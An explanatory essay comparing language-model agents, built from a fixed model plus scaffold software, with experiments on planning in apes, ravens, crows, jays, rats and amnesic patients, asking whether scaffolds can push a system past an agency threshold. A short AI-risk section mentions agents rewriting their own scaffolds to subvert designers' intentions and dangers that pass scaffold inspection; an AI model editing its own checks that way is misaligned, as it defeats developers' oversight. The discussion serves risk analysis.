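# Agency from software around a language model, compared with foresight in animals

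## Language-model agents, animal foresight and the idea of an agency threshold

A language-model agent is a computer system that works towards a goal over many steps by repeatedly calling a language model. The language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text. Ordinary software around it runs commands, keeps notes and sends the model its next input. Such agents write and repair computer programs, operate web browsers and compile research reports.

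Some animals also appear to work towards distant goals. A chimpanzee that makes a probe from a plant stem and carries it to a termite nest is preparing for a later meal. The chimpanzee's memory, hunger, planning and movement are all functions of one nervous system, which keeps learning throughout its life. In a language-model agent, engineers supply several of these functions as separate pieces of software, which they can replace without changing the model. The comparison bears on the old question of what makes something an agent, and on the newer question, about risk, of whether better software around a system that only produces text could make it a different sort of thing.

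### One call to a model

The model is the trained neural network alone. It takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. Software splits the incoming text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes the probability of each possible next token. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) write this as P(w_i | w_<i), the probability of token number i given all the tokens before it, in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*. For example, both "market" and "beach" are plausible after "I went to the". The software picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

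The call doesn't change the model's weights, so the next call starts from the same state. Sumers and colleagues describe models as "stateless" for this reason. A chatbot seems to remember the previous message only because software sends the whole conversation again every time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who call the company's Claude models, instructs them to do this and notes that the earlier replies need not have come from Claude. A programmer can make them up, and the model processes them the same way as real ones.

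Anthropic is testing a service that keeps a conversation on its servers for a few minutes so that the programmer doesn't have to resend it. The servers store the text, and the model's weights stay the same. Keeping weights fixed is current practice, though, and could change. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) comments on a paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues about a model that adjusts its own weights while in use.

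Everything a model takes into account in one call must fit in its context window, the limited amount of text, input and output together, that it can handle at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Claude Fable 5.2's window holds a million tokens, or roughly 2,500 pages based on Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, which equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. An agent that runs hundreds of commands can still fill the window with their output.

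### What the scaffold adds

The scaffold is the software around a model that calls it, stores information for it and carries out its actions. Many engineers call it the "harness". Some have tried to use "scaffold" for what the software assembles before the model runs and "harness" for what surrounds the model during the run, but this distinction does not hold in practice because the software keeps redoing that assembly during the run, as *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) observes.

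A small repair job shows which tasks the language model does and which the software around it does. In this example, a program that averages a list of numbers crashes when the list is empty. The steps below follow the loop that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The faulty program and the notes file are additions for illustration.

1. The user types the goal: return zero for an empty list, and make all the tests pass.
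2. The scaffold builds a prompt, the text that the model will receive. The user's sentence comes last, after general instructions, a list of tools with the format for requesting each one, and a description of the folder and of what the agent may do there.
3. The model produces its output, a short piece of structured text that requests the command for running the tests. This is a tool call: model output that the scaffold executes as a command, returning the result to the model. At this point nothing has yet happened on the computer.
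4. The scaffold recognises the format, checks the command against its permissions and runs it.
5. The tests fail with an error message about a division by zero. The scaffold adds both the request and the error to the end of the prompt and calls the model again.
6. The model produces a call to a planning tool, with a plan in three entries: add a check for empty lists, rerun the tests, report back. Another tool call writes a line into a notes file, saying that the crash comes from dividing by the length of the list and that no fix is in place yet.
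7. Over the next calls the model produces an edit to the program and then a request to rerun the tests. The scaffold carries out both, and the tests pass.
8. The model produces an ordinary message to the user with no tool call in it. The scaffold's stopping rule treats such a message as the end of the job, so it displays the message and waits.

The loop is the cycle from prompt to output to result and back. The tools are the operations that the scaffold will perform on request. The notes file is a memory store, meaning text or data kept outside the weights that the scaffold can put back into the context window later. If the user switched the computer off after step 6 and began a new session the next day, the first call would have no information about the error unless the scaffold put the note in the prompt. With the note, the model could go straight to the edit.

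The planner is harder to locate because this example has no separate planning program. The model writes the plan as text, and the scaffold stores the text and gives it back to the model. Sumers and colleagues describe more elaborate arrangements, in which program code calls the model to propose several actions, scores them and selects one before the system acts on the outside world.

The stopping rule in step 8 checks the form of the output, not whether it is true. If the model had reported a finished repair right after step 5, the loop would have ended with the program still broken. Scaffolds therefore often include further checks. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists validation, recovery from failures and budget limits among the functions of this software.

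Longer jobs also need compaction, which replaces the accumulated record with a shorter summary so that work can continue. In the loop in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the scaffold checks after each tool result whether the record has passed a set length, and compacts it if it has. Later calls cannot use anything the summary omits unless it is still saved in a file.

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, put the whole arrangement into a formula, A = ⟨M, H⟩, where A is the agent, M the model and H the harness. They divide H into six parts:

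- an interface that turns raw signals into something the model can take in
- a manager that selects what enters the context window
- the control loop
- an interface for actions
- a store for state and files
- a layer of checks and permissions

In this notation a fixed-model comparison is easy to state. The experimenter keeps M the same, changes H, and measures what happens to A.

M and H are harder to separate in such a comparison than the formula suggests. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) notes that developers now train models with particular scaffolds. The weights may therefore already suit one scaffold better than another. The division between M and H also changes over time, because newer models can do unaided what older ones needed extra software to do.

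### Foresight, instinct and habit

Foresight means acting now for a future situation that the actor represents in advance, not merely following an innate routine or trained habit. Much behaviour that serves the future does not meet this definition. *Instinct vs. Insight* (Suddendorf, Redshaw and Bulley, 2022) gives the example of a young squirrel that stores food although it has never lived through a winter. Natural selection has fitted this behaviour to the seasons, so the squirrel can store food without any idea of the cold or hunger to come.

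Trained habit can also look like planning. The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan described a fox terrier, Tony, who got out of the garden by lifting the gate's latch with his head and waiting for the gate to swing open. Tony may have learned only that pushing at that spot goes together with getting into the road, without understanding how a latch works. From such cases Morgan drew the rule now known as Morgan's Canon, which says that an action should not be explained by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will account for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021), which retells the story, reports the objection that evolution gives no reason to expect the simpler explanation to be the true one.

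Chimpanzees also provide a plausible case of foresight. In *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts* (2023), Musgrave, Koni and colleagues reviewed a year of video from termite nests in the Republic of Congo. They recorded adults with 143 fishing probes, 120 of which the chimpanzees had brought with them. Underground nests also require a stout stick to open a tunnel, and the chimpanzees sometimes brought one. They never brought one to the mounds above ground, where a finger or a twig is enough. Chimpanzees that bring the right tools for a nest seem to have some representation of where they are going.

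The cameras stood at the nests and often missed the start of the trip, so in some cases the chimpanzee may have seen the nest before it picked the stem. Musgrave and colleagues also class the behaviour as, at a minimum, planning for a current need such as hunger. That would not satisfy Suddendorf and Corballis (2007), who require in *The evolution of foresight* that the problem not be apparent yet, and that researchers rule out chance, instinct and learned responses to cues. They were concerned with "mental time travel", a narrower ability than foresight in general, which means imagining a particular future event much as one relives a past one. They found no convincing evidence of it outside humans. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the experiments on animal planning.

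The repair agent has features that resemble all of these cases. Automatic compaction is a little like the squirrel's hoard, because a programmer built in a routine to handle a filling context window, and nothing in the system has to represent a full one. Running the tests before editing the code could be a habit learned in training. The stored plan, by contrast, represents a future situation in words, because it describes a step (rerunning the tests) that makes sense only after an edit that has not yet been made. How much this matters depends on how the rest of the system uses the plan.

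### What people mean by an agency threshold

An agency threshold is a level or combination of capacities at which a system becomes an agent, or the kind of agent that matters for risk. The phrase can refer to at least three ideas, and an argument that switches between them will be faulty.

One way to define an agency threshold is by level of performance. Guo and colleagues mention grading agents by time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes with a fixed probability. The threshold could be set at tasks that take a skilled person a full day, regardless of how the system completes them. A scaffold that requests a thousand different repairs and keeps whichever one passes the tests might then meet the threshold without notes or a plan.

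A threshold can also be a list of parts that must all be present. Guo and colleagues define an agent by five operations organised around a task: perception, keeping track of state, reasoning and deciding, action, and adapting to feedback. A single model call does not meet this definition. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* treats a single call as a degenerate agent call, limited to one answer and no outside action, so it places no threshold between a model call and an agent call. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the harness as whatever turns a stateless text engine into a "stateful, goal-directed agent", so adding the harness crosses the threshold by definition. This definition is convenient for engineers, but it cannot be used to determine whether something important has changed.

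How the parts are joined also matters. If the repair agent loses the code that puts the notes file back into the prompt, it still has every part on the list: the loop runs, the tools work, and the file fills up with sensible notes. After a restart, however, the model receives nothing about the division by zero, and the agent has to find the fault again. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this kind of failure in general terms, as memory that accumulates when nothing specifies which of it is relevant to the current task.

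Integrated foresight, in which memory, motivation, planning and learning belong to one system and change together, is the most demanding of the three ideas when the standard comes from animals. A notes file that is fed back into the prompt is a connection because it changes what the model receives on the next call, but it does not change the weights or whatever dispositions training put there.

### Why it matters for AI risk

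A developer who tests a model before release tests its weights inside a particular scaffold. If the relevant threshold lies in the weights, the result should hold until somebody trains the model further. If a change in software can also move the system past the threshold, the result may become outdated much sooner, because anyone with access to the model can build a new scaffold after release without paying for training. The developer may never see that scaffold.

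A programming agent could also rewrite its own scaffold, which consists of files it can edit. Sumers and colleagues warned in 2023 that letting an agent write new procedures for itself is significantly riskier than letting it store facts or experiences, because the new code could contain bugs or "allow an agent to subvert its designers' intentions".

The permission check in step 4 of the repair job and the stopping rule in step 8 are ordinary code, which people can read and change, while nobody can read a model's dispositions from its billions of weights in the same way. This is an advantage if the danger comes from the scaffold, because inspectors can examine it, but if the danger comes from the weights and the scaffold only gives the model a way to act, the scaffold could pass inspection and the agent would still be dangerous.

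Whether a system can cross an agency threshold when its software changes but the model's weights do not depends on how the threshold is defined. If it is a list of parts, the answer is close to yes by definition, since a scaffold can supply a missing part. If it is a level of performance, comparisons that keep the model fixed can provide an answer, though the model may perform better with the scaffold it was trained with. The hard case is a threshold defined by how the parts are joined. Measurements help there, but the answer also depends on whether a store outside the model can be part of what does the thinking, which philosophers debate under the name of extended cognition.

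## Experiments on planning in animals

The chimpanzees that carried probes to termite nests may already have been hungry, and some may have seen the nest before they picked the stem. A laboratory test can avoid the second problem by hiding the task while the animal prepares for it. In the 1920s, Wolfgang Köhler, a psychologist who studied chimpanzees, suggested putting a reward in one room and the means of getting it in another, and letting the animal into the two rooms at different times. Experiments on planning in apes have roughly followed his design, according to *Great apes can defer exchange* (Osvath and Persson, 2013).

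Psychologists call this kind of experiment a spoon test, after an Estonian folktale. A girl dreams of a party where she can't eat the dessert because she has no spoon, and the next night she takes a spoon to bed. An animal passes the test if it takes an object it will need later while the reward is still out of reach. An animal that simply liked the object would also pass, and much of the argument over these experiments is about how to distinguish that liking from planning.

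### Great apes that save tools

Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes save tools for future use*, tested bonobos and orangutans in Leipzig. The apes first learned to get grapes out of a container by pushing a thin plastic pipe into a slot. In the test, a transparent panel blocked the container, and the pipe lay in the room with three useless objects. The ape could take any of these items before it had to leave for an hour. While it was away, the researchers removed the panel and cleared away the remaining objects, so the ape could get the grapes only if it had carried the pipe out and brought it back.

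Three bonobos and three orangutans each had 16 attempts. Science News' *Mental Leap* reports an average of seven successes, though one ape succeeded 15 times and another only twice. Two of the apes also did a version with a 14-hour overnight delay. Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead* reports that Dokana, an orangutan, succeeded more than half the time, and Kuno, a bonobo, succeeded on eight of 12 attempts. In another experiment, apes succeeded even though they couldn't see the container while choosing. One orangutan came back with the wrong tool and reshaped it until it worked.

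The psychologist Daniel Povinelli was not persuaded. He told Science News that the apes had trained with the pipe but had no experience with the other objects, which "might as well be books of Shakespeare". He also noted that most of the apes did not bring the pipe back consistently until about halfway through the experiment, as he would expect if they were gradually learning to associate having the pipe with getting grapes. Such learning doesn't require any idea of the future.

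Mulcahy and Call had run a control to test this explanation, but the two magazines describe it differently. According to Scientific American, apes saw the tools but no container, and earned a treat just for bringing back the right tool. Most failed to do so, which suggests that associating the tool with a treat was not enough to make an ape carry it around. According to Science News, the researchers took the grapes away after the first showing, and the apes rarely or never brought the pipe. That would be weaker evidence, because ordinary learning would also lead an animal to stop carrying a pipe that earned it nothing.

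Mathias and Helena Osvath tried a more direct control in 2008, with two chimpanzees and an orangutan. The tool was a hose for drinking fruit soup, and the apes would get the soup a little over an hour later. They chose the hose even over a grape they could eat at once. But when the Osvaths offered a second hose to apes that had already taken one, the apes preferred the grape. If they had valued the hose only because of its past connection with soup, they should have wanted the second as much as the first. Scientific American's *Nevermore, or Tomorrow?* reports that experiments of this type have ruled out simple association in apes.

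Suddendorf, Corballis and Collier-Baker objected to each of the four experiments in the study. Osvath (2010), in *Great ape foresight is looking great*, replied that they had overlooked how the experiments served as controls for one another. The dispute was mainly about whether the apes imagined the later event, as people do in mental time travel. One can accept that the three apes chose sensibly for later without accepting that they imagined the later event. Three apes are also a small sample for a claim about two species.

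### Swapping a token for food

Another test of apes replaces the tool with a token, an object whose only use is that a person will later trade food for it. In 2008 Dufour and Sterck trained chimpanzees to make this trade immediately, then added an hour's delay between picking up the token and trading it. The chimpanzees failed, although they passed a tool test like Mulcahy and Call's. Suddendorf and Corballis took the failure as a sign that ape foresight is surprisingly poor.

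Osvath and Persson repeated the experiment, with some changes, on two chimpanzees and two orangutans at a Swedish zoo. The token was a strip of bent metal, which none of the apes had preferred before training. After 5 to 14 practice trades, the apes chose one object from a tray of four. Fifteen minutes later, a different person appeared in another place and asked for the strip.

Manda, a chimpanzee, chose the strip on nine of 13 attempts and traded it each time. Naong, an orangutan, chose it on 12 of 13 and traded it on 11. The other orangutan, Dunja, chose it on 11 of 14 but never traded it, because each time she went to sit with Naong and he took it from her. The second chimpanzee refused to take part. In another version, the objects lay on the floor of a room and the apes could take as many as they wanted. Three of the apes made successful trades in this version. Manda took the strip from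 the room every time but traded it on only half of her attempts.

So apes can manage a delayed trade, and the failure in 2008 does not show a general limit. Osvath and Persson cautioned that the apes might have taken the strip because training had made it attractive, and later handed it over because a person was holding out a hand, without connecting the two. But Dufour and Sterck's chimpanzees had also had plenty of training with their token and they left it behind, so an attractive object doesn't seem to be enough. Osvath and Persson's apes may have succeeded because their zookeepers routinely trade food for things the apes have picked up. An ape may have to learn that people are reliable trading partners before it will save something for them.

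Monkeys have done worse. Capuchins and Tonkean macaques failed the delayed trade, and long-tailed macaques did not carry a tool for later use without extensive step-by-step training.

### Ravens

In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) tested whether birds could plan for things other than storing food, for which they might have evolved a specialised skill. Ravens suited this question because they do not habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. The study used five hand-raised ravens, with four in the tool task and four in the bartering task.

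In the tool task, a raven learned over five trials to open a box of food with a stone, and it also learned that certain other objects did not work. The next day it saw the box with food inside but had no stone, and the researchers took the box away while it watched. An hour later, in a different place, it could choose one object from a tray holding the stone and three of the useless objects. The researchers returned the box 15 minutes after the choice. The bartering task was similar, except that the ravens had 35 training trials with a token and could choose three times in a row from a fresh tray.

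Kabadayi and Osvath then lengthened the delay to 17 hours. In two further experiments, they added a small piece of food to the tray. The table shows the birds' combined results.

| Experiment | Stone chosen | Stone then used | Token chosen | Token then used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute delay | 50 of 56 | 43 of 50 | 143 of 144 | 111 of 143 |
| 17-hour delay | 17 of 18 | 16 of 17 | 24 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
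| 15-minute delay, with food on the tray | 31 of 42 | 30 of 31 | 41 of 56 | 37 of 41 |
| Very short delay, with food on the tray | 42 of 42 | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 | 56 of 56 |

One female raven took no part in the later tool experiments because she had found a way to open the box without a stone. The ravens wanted the food, since they took it every time the tray held food but no stone or token.

Kabadayi and Osvath emphasize two findings. Every bird chose the right object on its first attempt in each task, before it could have learned from the result of such a choice. When food was on the tray, the birds chose the stone or token about 73% of the time with the longer delay and every time with the very short one. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that the delay should have made no difference if these objects had a fixed value to the birds.

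The second argument is weaker than it looks, because either of two things might have made the stone more attractive to the birds in the last experiment. They walked past the box or the trading partner on their way to the tray, so they had just been reminded of the reward, although they couldn't see it from the tray. They had also had many more rewarded trials by then than at the start.

Before their first attempts, the ravens had used stones to get food but had not chosen one for later use. The psychologists Alex Taylor and Jonathan Redshaw, commenting on the study in Scientific American, thought the ravens could simply have learned to associate the tool with very good food. The study had no second-tool control like the one used with apes. Redshaw also suggested destroying the box in front of the raven to see whether the bird still took the stone.

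### How association could produce the same choices

Johan Lind worked out this objection in detail in *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018). He simulated both the raven study and Mulcahy and Call's ape study using a learning model that does not represent future events. The model stores v(S→B), the estimated value of responding to a stimulus S with a behaviour B, and w(S), the value that the stimulus has acquired from what tends to follow it. Psychologists call this acquired value conditioned reinforcement. It makes the sound of a clicker rewarding to a dog that has often heard it just before getting a biscuit.

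Suppose that the animal meets S, does B and then meets a new stimulus S′. The model changes its two numbers as follows:

Δv(S→B) = α_v [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α_w [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Here u(S′) is the inborn value of whatever came next, which is high for food and zero for a stone. The two α terms set the speed of learning. Each update moves the old estimate part of the way towards the value of what followed. A higher v(S→B) makes the model more likely to choose behaviour B.

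The raven task then goes like this. The numbers are only for illustration: food is worth 10 and each α is 0.2.

1. In training, the raven holds the stone, drops it into the box and gets food. The stone's acquired value rises from 0 to 2, then to 3.6, and reaches about 6.7 after five trials.
2. Picking up a stone leads to holding a stone. Since holding one is now worth something, the value of picking one up rises too.
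3. The other objects never lead to food, so their values stay close to zero.
4. At the tray the next day, the raven takes the stone because picking it up has the highest value. This works on the first attempt, and the box doesn't have to enter into it.
5. The box returns 15 minutes later. The box and the stone together trigger the trained response, and the raven gets its food.
6. If the tray also holds a titbit worth 3, the raven still usually takes the stone. An observer might call this self-control.

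This explanation can mostly account for the long delay, because the stone became valuable during training, when food followed immediately, and it keeps that value overnight. The bird does have to keep the stone or remember where it put it, but ravens habitually hide things.

Lind concluded that associative learning could account for all the results of the two studies and could not be ruled out. This conclusion is about what the experiments can show. It leaves open how ravens choose, because a simulation that reproduces a bird's choices may work quite differently from the bird.

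Some evidence from children also suggests that a spoon test can give a false positive. In a 2018 study by Dickerson, Ainge and Seed, children saw a problem and later chose between two objects. Both objects had been valuable to them, but only one would solve the problem. Children under five chose at random, though they could remember which problem they had seen. If only one valuable object had been on offer, the same children might well have seemed to be planning.

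### Crows with several useful tools

Experimenters can fix this by giving the animal several tools that have all earned it food, and making the right choice depend on which task is coming. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) used this design in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*. The team included Taylor and Suddendorf, who had both been sceptical of earlier results, and Nicola Clayton, who had argued for planning in jays. They preregistered the study, committing to the method in advance.

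Nine wild-caught crows started training with three devices. They had to use a stick to get meat out of a tube, use a stone to open a box with a collapsing platform, and drop a hook into a slot to work a food dispenser. Three of the crows never learned to use all three devices.

The other six then learned the timetable of the test, using only the tube. A crow looked at the tube for one minute and moved next door. Five minutes later it could choose one item from a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball and a piece of food. After another ten minutes, it could go back to the tube with its choice. On some trials the tube held meat and the food on offer was a bit of apple, which crows like less, so the stick was the best choice. On others the tube held apple and the food on offer was meat, so it was best to take the meat immediately. Four crows learned to make the better choice, in 20 to 25 trials each.

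The test no longer included the tube. The four crows saw the platform box and the dispenser in alternate trials, five of each. They had used both devices before, but never on this schedule. The stick was now the tool that had most recently earned food, so a crow that chose by value alone should have picked it. A crow choosing at random would be right in about two of the ten trials.

Neptune chose correctly nine times out of ten, Triton and Uranus seven times each, and Saturn three times. The three successful crows switched between stone and hook according to which device they had seen, and they showed no sign of learning during the test. None of the crows ever took the apple or the ball, so one could argue that they were choosing among three objects, not five. Boeckle and colleagues recalculated on that basis, and the same three crows still did better than chance.

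These results are hard to explain if the crows choose by a fixed value for each tool, as in the illustration above. But a more elaborate associative explanation is possible. During training the crows had learned that the stone goes with the platform box. If the memory of seeing that box five minutes ago makes the stone attractive, a crow will pick the stone without any thought of meeting the box again.

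Boeckle and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot completely rule out something like this, but they consider it unlikely given the delays and the new combinations. They propose removing or destroying the box while the crow watches, much the same check that Redshaw wanted for ravens. A crow that relies on its memory of the box should still choose the stone, while one that expects to use the stone should eat the apple instead.

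### Jays that store food for the morning

Jays hide food in the wild, so experiments on them have to account for instinct as well as association. In the best-known one, from 2007, Raby and colleagues studied western scrub-jays (also called California scrub-jays). For six days, each bird spent each morning in one of two compartments. One always had food in the first two hours, and the other never did. On the sixth evening, the birds could store food in both compartments for the first time, and they stored more in the one that never had food in the morning. In a second experiment, the compartments provided different foods, and the birds tended to store in each the food it usually lacked.

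This summary follows the account in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021), where the jays stored food on a single evening. In Zentall's account (*Episodic memory in animals?*, 2025), they stored food every night. The first account is probably right, because Clayton took part in both the original study and the one by Amodio and colleagues. The difference matters because a bird that stores food repeatedly can learn from the results. When it recovers its food, it may remember having put it there, link that action with the good result, and do the same again next time. Such learning can't explain a result from a single evening, but Amodio and colleagues point out that it could explain several other jay experiments, which gave the birds two or three rounds of storing.

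Sara Shettleworth, a psychologist, suggested that jays may simply tend to store a food wherever they have found less of it before. Spreading food out would protect most of it from a thief who discovers one hiding place, and the jays would only need to remember where food has been. Wild American crows do something similar when they carry walnuts as far as two kilometres from the tree before hiding them.

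In Raby's experiment, a bird planning for the next day and a bird simply spreading its food around would behave the same way, because the compartment that had been empty in the past would also be empty the next day. Amodio and colleagues used a changing schedule to distinguish the two behaviours in another species, the Eurasian jay. Each bird visited compartments A, B and C in turn over nine days. In the second of their two experiments, which they preregistered, food was present every other day.

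A bird that started with food on day 1 visited A on days 1, 4 and 7 and found food there twice. On day 10 it would be back in A, and the pattern meant there would be no food that day. A planner should therefore store food in A, while a spreader should prefer B, where the bird had found food only once.

The jays did neither. Six birds completed each experiment, and their behaviour in the second was best described as spreading food evenly over the compartments. One bird, for example, hid 25 items in groups of nine, eight and eight. The researchers compared several statistical models and, given the data, calculated a probability of 0.72 for even storage, 0.16 for Shettleworth's explanation and 0.002 for planning. In the first experiment, which used two foods, the most probable model was that each bird followed its own food preferences and ignored the compartments.

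The study by Amodio and colleagues does not overturn Raby's. It used a different species, a pattern that was much harder to follow, and visits of 15 minutes rather than two hours. Each bird had only one test in each experiment, and some hid almost nothing. In the first experiment, one jay stored a single item and another stored none. Amodio and colleagues say their design could have missed a modest effect, though probably not a very large one, and they call for repeats of both studies.

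*Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory through the incidental encoding* notes that later work did not replicate some other results on Eurasian jays, concerning how they protect their stores from thieves. Those experiments did not test planning, but the failed replications are a reason to be wary of any unreplicated result from a handful of jays.

### How far the evidence goes

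Zentall takes the jay, ape and raven experiments together as evidence that animals can prepare for needs they don't yet have. His review does not discuss Amodio's experiments with jays or Lind's simulations, so it gives the favourable side. Whether the animals really had no current need is a separate question, which depends on how hunger affects their choices.

The sceptics have a strong case against some of the experiments and a weaker one against others. If the animals simply attached a fixed value to the right object, that could explain most of what the ravens did. It is a poorer explanation for the apes that turned down a second hose, and it fails for the three crows that switched tools. Sceptics can still explain the crows' behaviour by a subtler form of association, but then the two sides disagree more about what goes on in the bird than about what it will do.

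All these successes come from very few animals, often ones with long experience of people and experiments. Markus Boeckle, who later led the crow study, wondered whether the five ravens might be "the Albert Einsteins [of] the raven world". The tasks are also narrow. The animal has already learned what each object does, chooses between a few objects on a tray or a floor, and never waits longer than a night. Boeckle and colleagues regard their crows as prime candidates for meeting the stricter criteria for mental time travel, but had not yet tested them against those criteria.

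Within those limits, some apes, ravens and crows can choose an object that will be useful for a later task, even though the task is out of sight at the time. The crows also chose objects that suited the particular task to come. The experiments have not established whether any of these animals is thinking of that task when it chooses.

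## How memory, motivation and planning are joined in an animal

The crows' behavior did not show how they chose the right tool. Brain injuries and recordings from neurons provide a different kind of evidence about foresight. Researchers can see which abilities fail together after an injury, and what happens in the brain just before an animal moves.

In integrated foresight, memory, motivation, planning and learning affect one another. A loss of memory should impair planning, a change in appetite should change the plan, and a failed plan should change how the next one is made. Sharing a body is not enough for integration, since a dog's digestion and hearing do that and the dog can still go deaf without digesting any differently.

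### Memory and the imagined future

To treat the patient HM's epilepsy, surgeons removed the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe, from both sides of his brain, along with tissue around it. After that he could not form new memories of events. When somebody asked him in 1992 what he thought he would do the next day, he replied, "Whatever is beneficial." *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* (Mullally and Maguire, 2014) reports that he answered other questions about his future with something from the distant past, or not at all.

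Nobody tested HM's imagination formally. In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) tested five other amnesic patients, whose damage was mainly in the hippocampus, and ten healthy people of similar age, education and intelligence. Each person heard ten short prompts and described an invented scene for each one. Seven prompts were everyday settings, such as a beach or a pub, and three were possible events in the person's own future, such as something that might happen the next weekend.

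The patients' scenes averaged 27.5 on a richness scale from 0 to 60, compared with 45.1 for the healthy group, and the pattern was the same for both kinds of prompt. The patients' scenes particularly lacked a layout. The patients made fewer than half as many references to where things were as the healthy group did, and they tended to describe what they imagined as separate images. "There is no scene in front of me here," said one patient quoted by Mullally and Maguire. Poor storytelling doesn't seem to be the cause, because in another study that Mullally and Maguire review, amnesic patients who struggled to imagine their futures could still tell detailed stories about drawings in front of them.

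One of the five patients, P01, imagined scenes as well as the healthy group did, despite severe amnesia. Scans later showed activity in what remained of his right hippocampus, and Mullally and Maguire think the surviving tissue was enough for the task. Squire, in *Sparing of spatial mental imagery in patients with hippocampal lesions*, gives reasons for doubt. Six patients with shrunken hippocampi did as well as healthy people on tasks such as mentally folding a cube, although they were worse at remembering the materials later. Post-mortem examination of two earlier patients with similar shrinkage found that they had lost nearly all their hippocampal neurons. Seven of the patients who failed to imagine scenes had also had limbic encephalitis, an inflammation that can damage other parts of the brain.

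Folding a cube is much simpler than picturing a crowded beach, and Squire allows that more elaborate images might need the hippocampus. A large study of healthy people also favours Mullally and Maguire. Clark, Hotchin and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying the Cognitive Processes Underpinning Hippocampal-Dependent Tasks*, found that memory for one's own life, thinking about the future and finding one's way were related, and that the ability to construct scenes explained the relationship better than memory did.

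The dispute matters less for the question of integration than it might seem, because both views make imagination depend on something that memory also needs. Mullally and Maguire think the hippocampus builds the scenes that memory and imagination both use, while Squire thinks it may supply the remembered details that imagination combines.

It seems that a person can favour the future without picturing it, perhaps by following a general rule that waiting is worthwhile. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* describes research by Kwan and colleagues in which people with hippocampal amnesia could not imagine detailed future events, yet made relatively normal decisions about the future. In a later study, healthy people became more willing to wait for a reward when researchers prompted them to imagine spending it. The prompt did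 not have this effect on people with amnesia, but without it they were about as willing to wait as healthy people.

### Routes that run ahead of the rat

Rats can't describe what they imagine, but researchers can record from their place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when the animal is in a particular spot. A computer can use the pattern of firing to work out where the rat is, though sometimes the pattern corresponds to a place where the rat isn't.

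This often happens at a fork in a maze, where a rat may stop and turn its head back and forth. *The hippocampus and exploration* describes recordings by Johnson and Redish in which cells representing other parts of the maze fired in a coordinated way while the rat was at a high-stakes choice point. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found that the activity could alternate between two upcoming paths eight times a second. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*, the alternation grew stronger as the rat approached the fork but did not appear to directly control which path it took.

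Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, found a closer connection between place cell sequences and what the animal did next. Four rats searched for liquid chocolate in an arena two metres square with 36 possible reward sites. After finding chocolate at an unpredictable site, a rat could get more at a "home" site, which the researchers moved only between days. The researchers recorded up to 250 neurons at once.

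While the rat stood still, its place cells sometimes fired in a sequence that traced a path across the arena in about a tenth of a second. When the rat was away from home, these paths tended to end at home. They also resembled the route the rat was about to take more than the one it had just taken. In the first 19 trials of each day, the researchers never repeated an unpredictable site, so every trip home had a new combination of start and finish. The sequences still matched the coming route, which a simple replay of old journeys would not easily produce.

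Sequences that predict a route might only accompany a decision made elsewhere in the brain. Damage to the hippocampus provides a better test of its role. In *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012) found that such damage made rats' choices less accurate in a task where the rewarded place changed. But *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can still take new routes to a goal that stays in the same place. The hippocampus may matter most when an animal has only recently learned its goal.

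*Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface* (Lai, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a rat can deliberately produce the place-cell firing pattern for a distant place. The researchers first recorded rats' place cells while the rats ran on a treadmill towards a series of goals in a virtual arena. They used the recordings to train a program that estimated each rat's position. They then disconnected the treadmill and moved the rat through the arena according to the program's estimate, so the rat had to produce the firing pattern for a place other than its current location to reach a goal.

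Three of the four rats succeeded. They took 15.1 seconds per goal on average, compared with 6.9 seconds when running, and the program's delay accounted for a few seconds of the difference. In another task, the rat stayed in the centre and used the same kind of activity to steer a virtual object to the goal and hold it there. The rats did some of this without moving the treadmill, once for 44 seconds. Lai and colleagues found that the recorded activity fitted the real goals much better than randomly reassigned ones, so aimless wandering through a mental map cannot explain the success.

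However, the goal was a tall, visible marker, and the reward came as soon as the rat or the object reached it, so the rats did not have to prepare for anything out of sight. In *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, rats learned to activate the hippocampal pattern for a place the experimenters had chosen, without a specific cue, and they adapted when the target changed.

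The activity that rats controlled in Lai and colleagues' experiment lasted for seconds and did not depend on the very fast bursts that Pfeiffer and Foster recorded. Similar fast sequences occur during sleep, and nobody knows whether a waking rat can control them. Together, these results do not show that rats deliberately run through their routes before choosing one, and Lai and colleagues do not claim that they do.

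### Wanting something later

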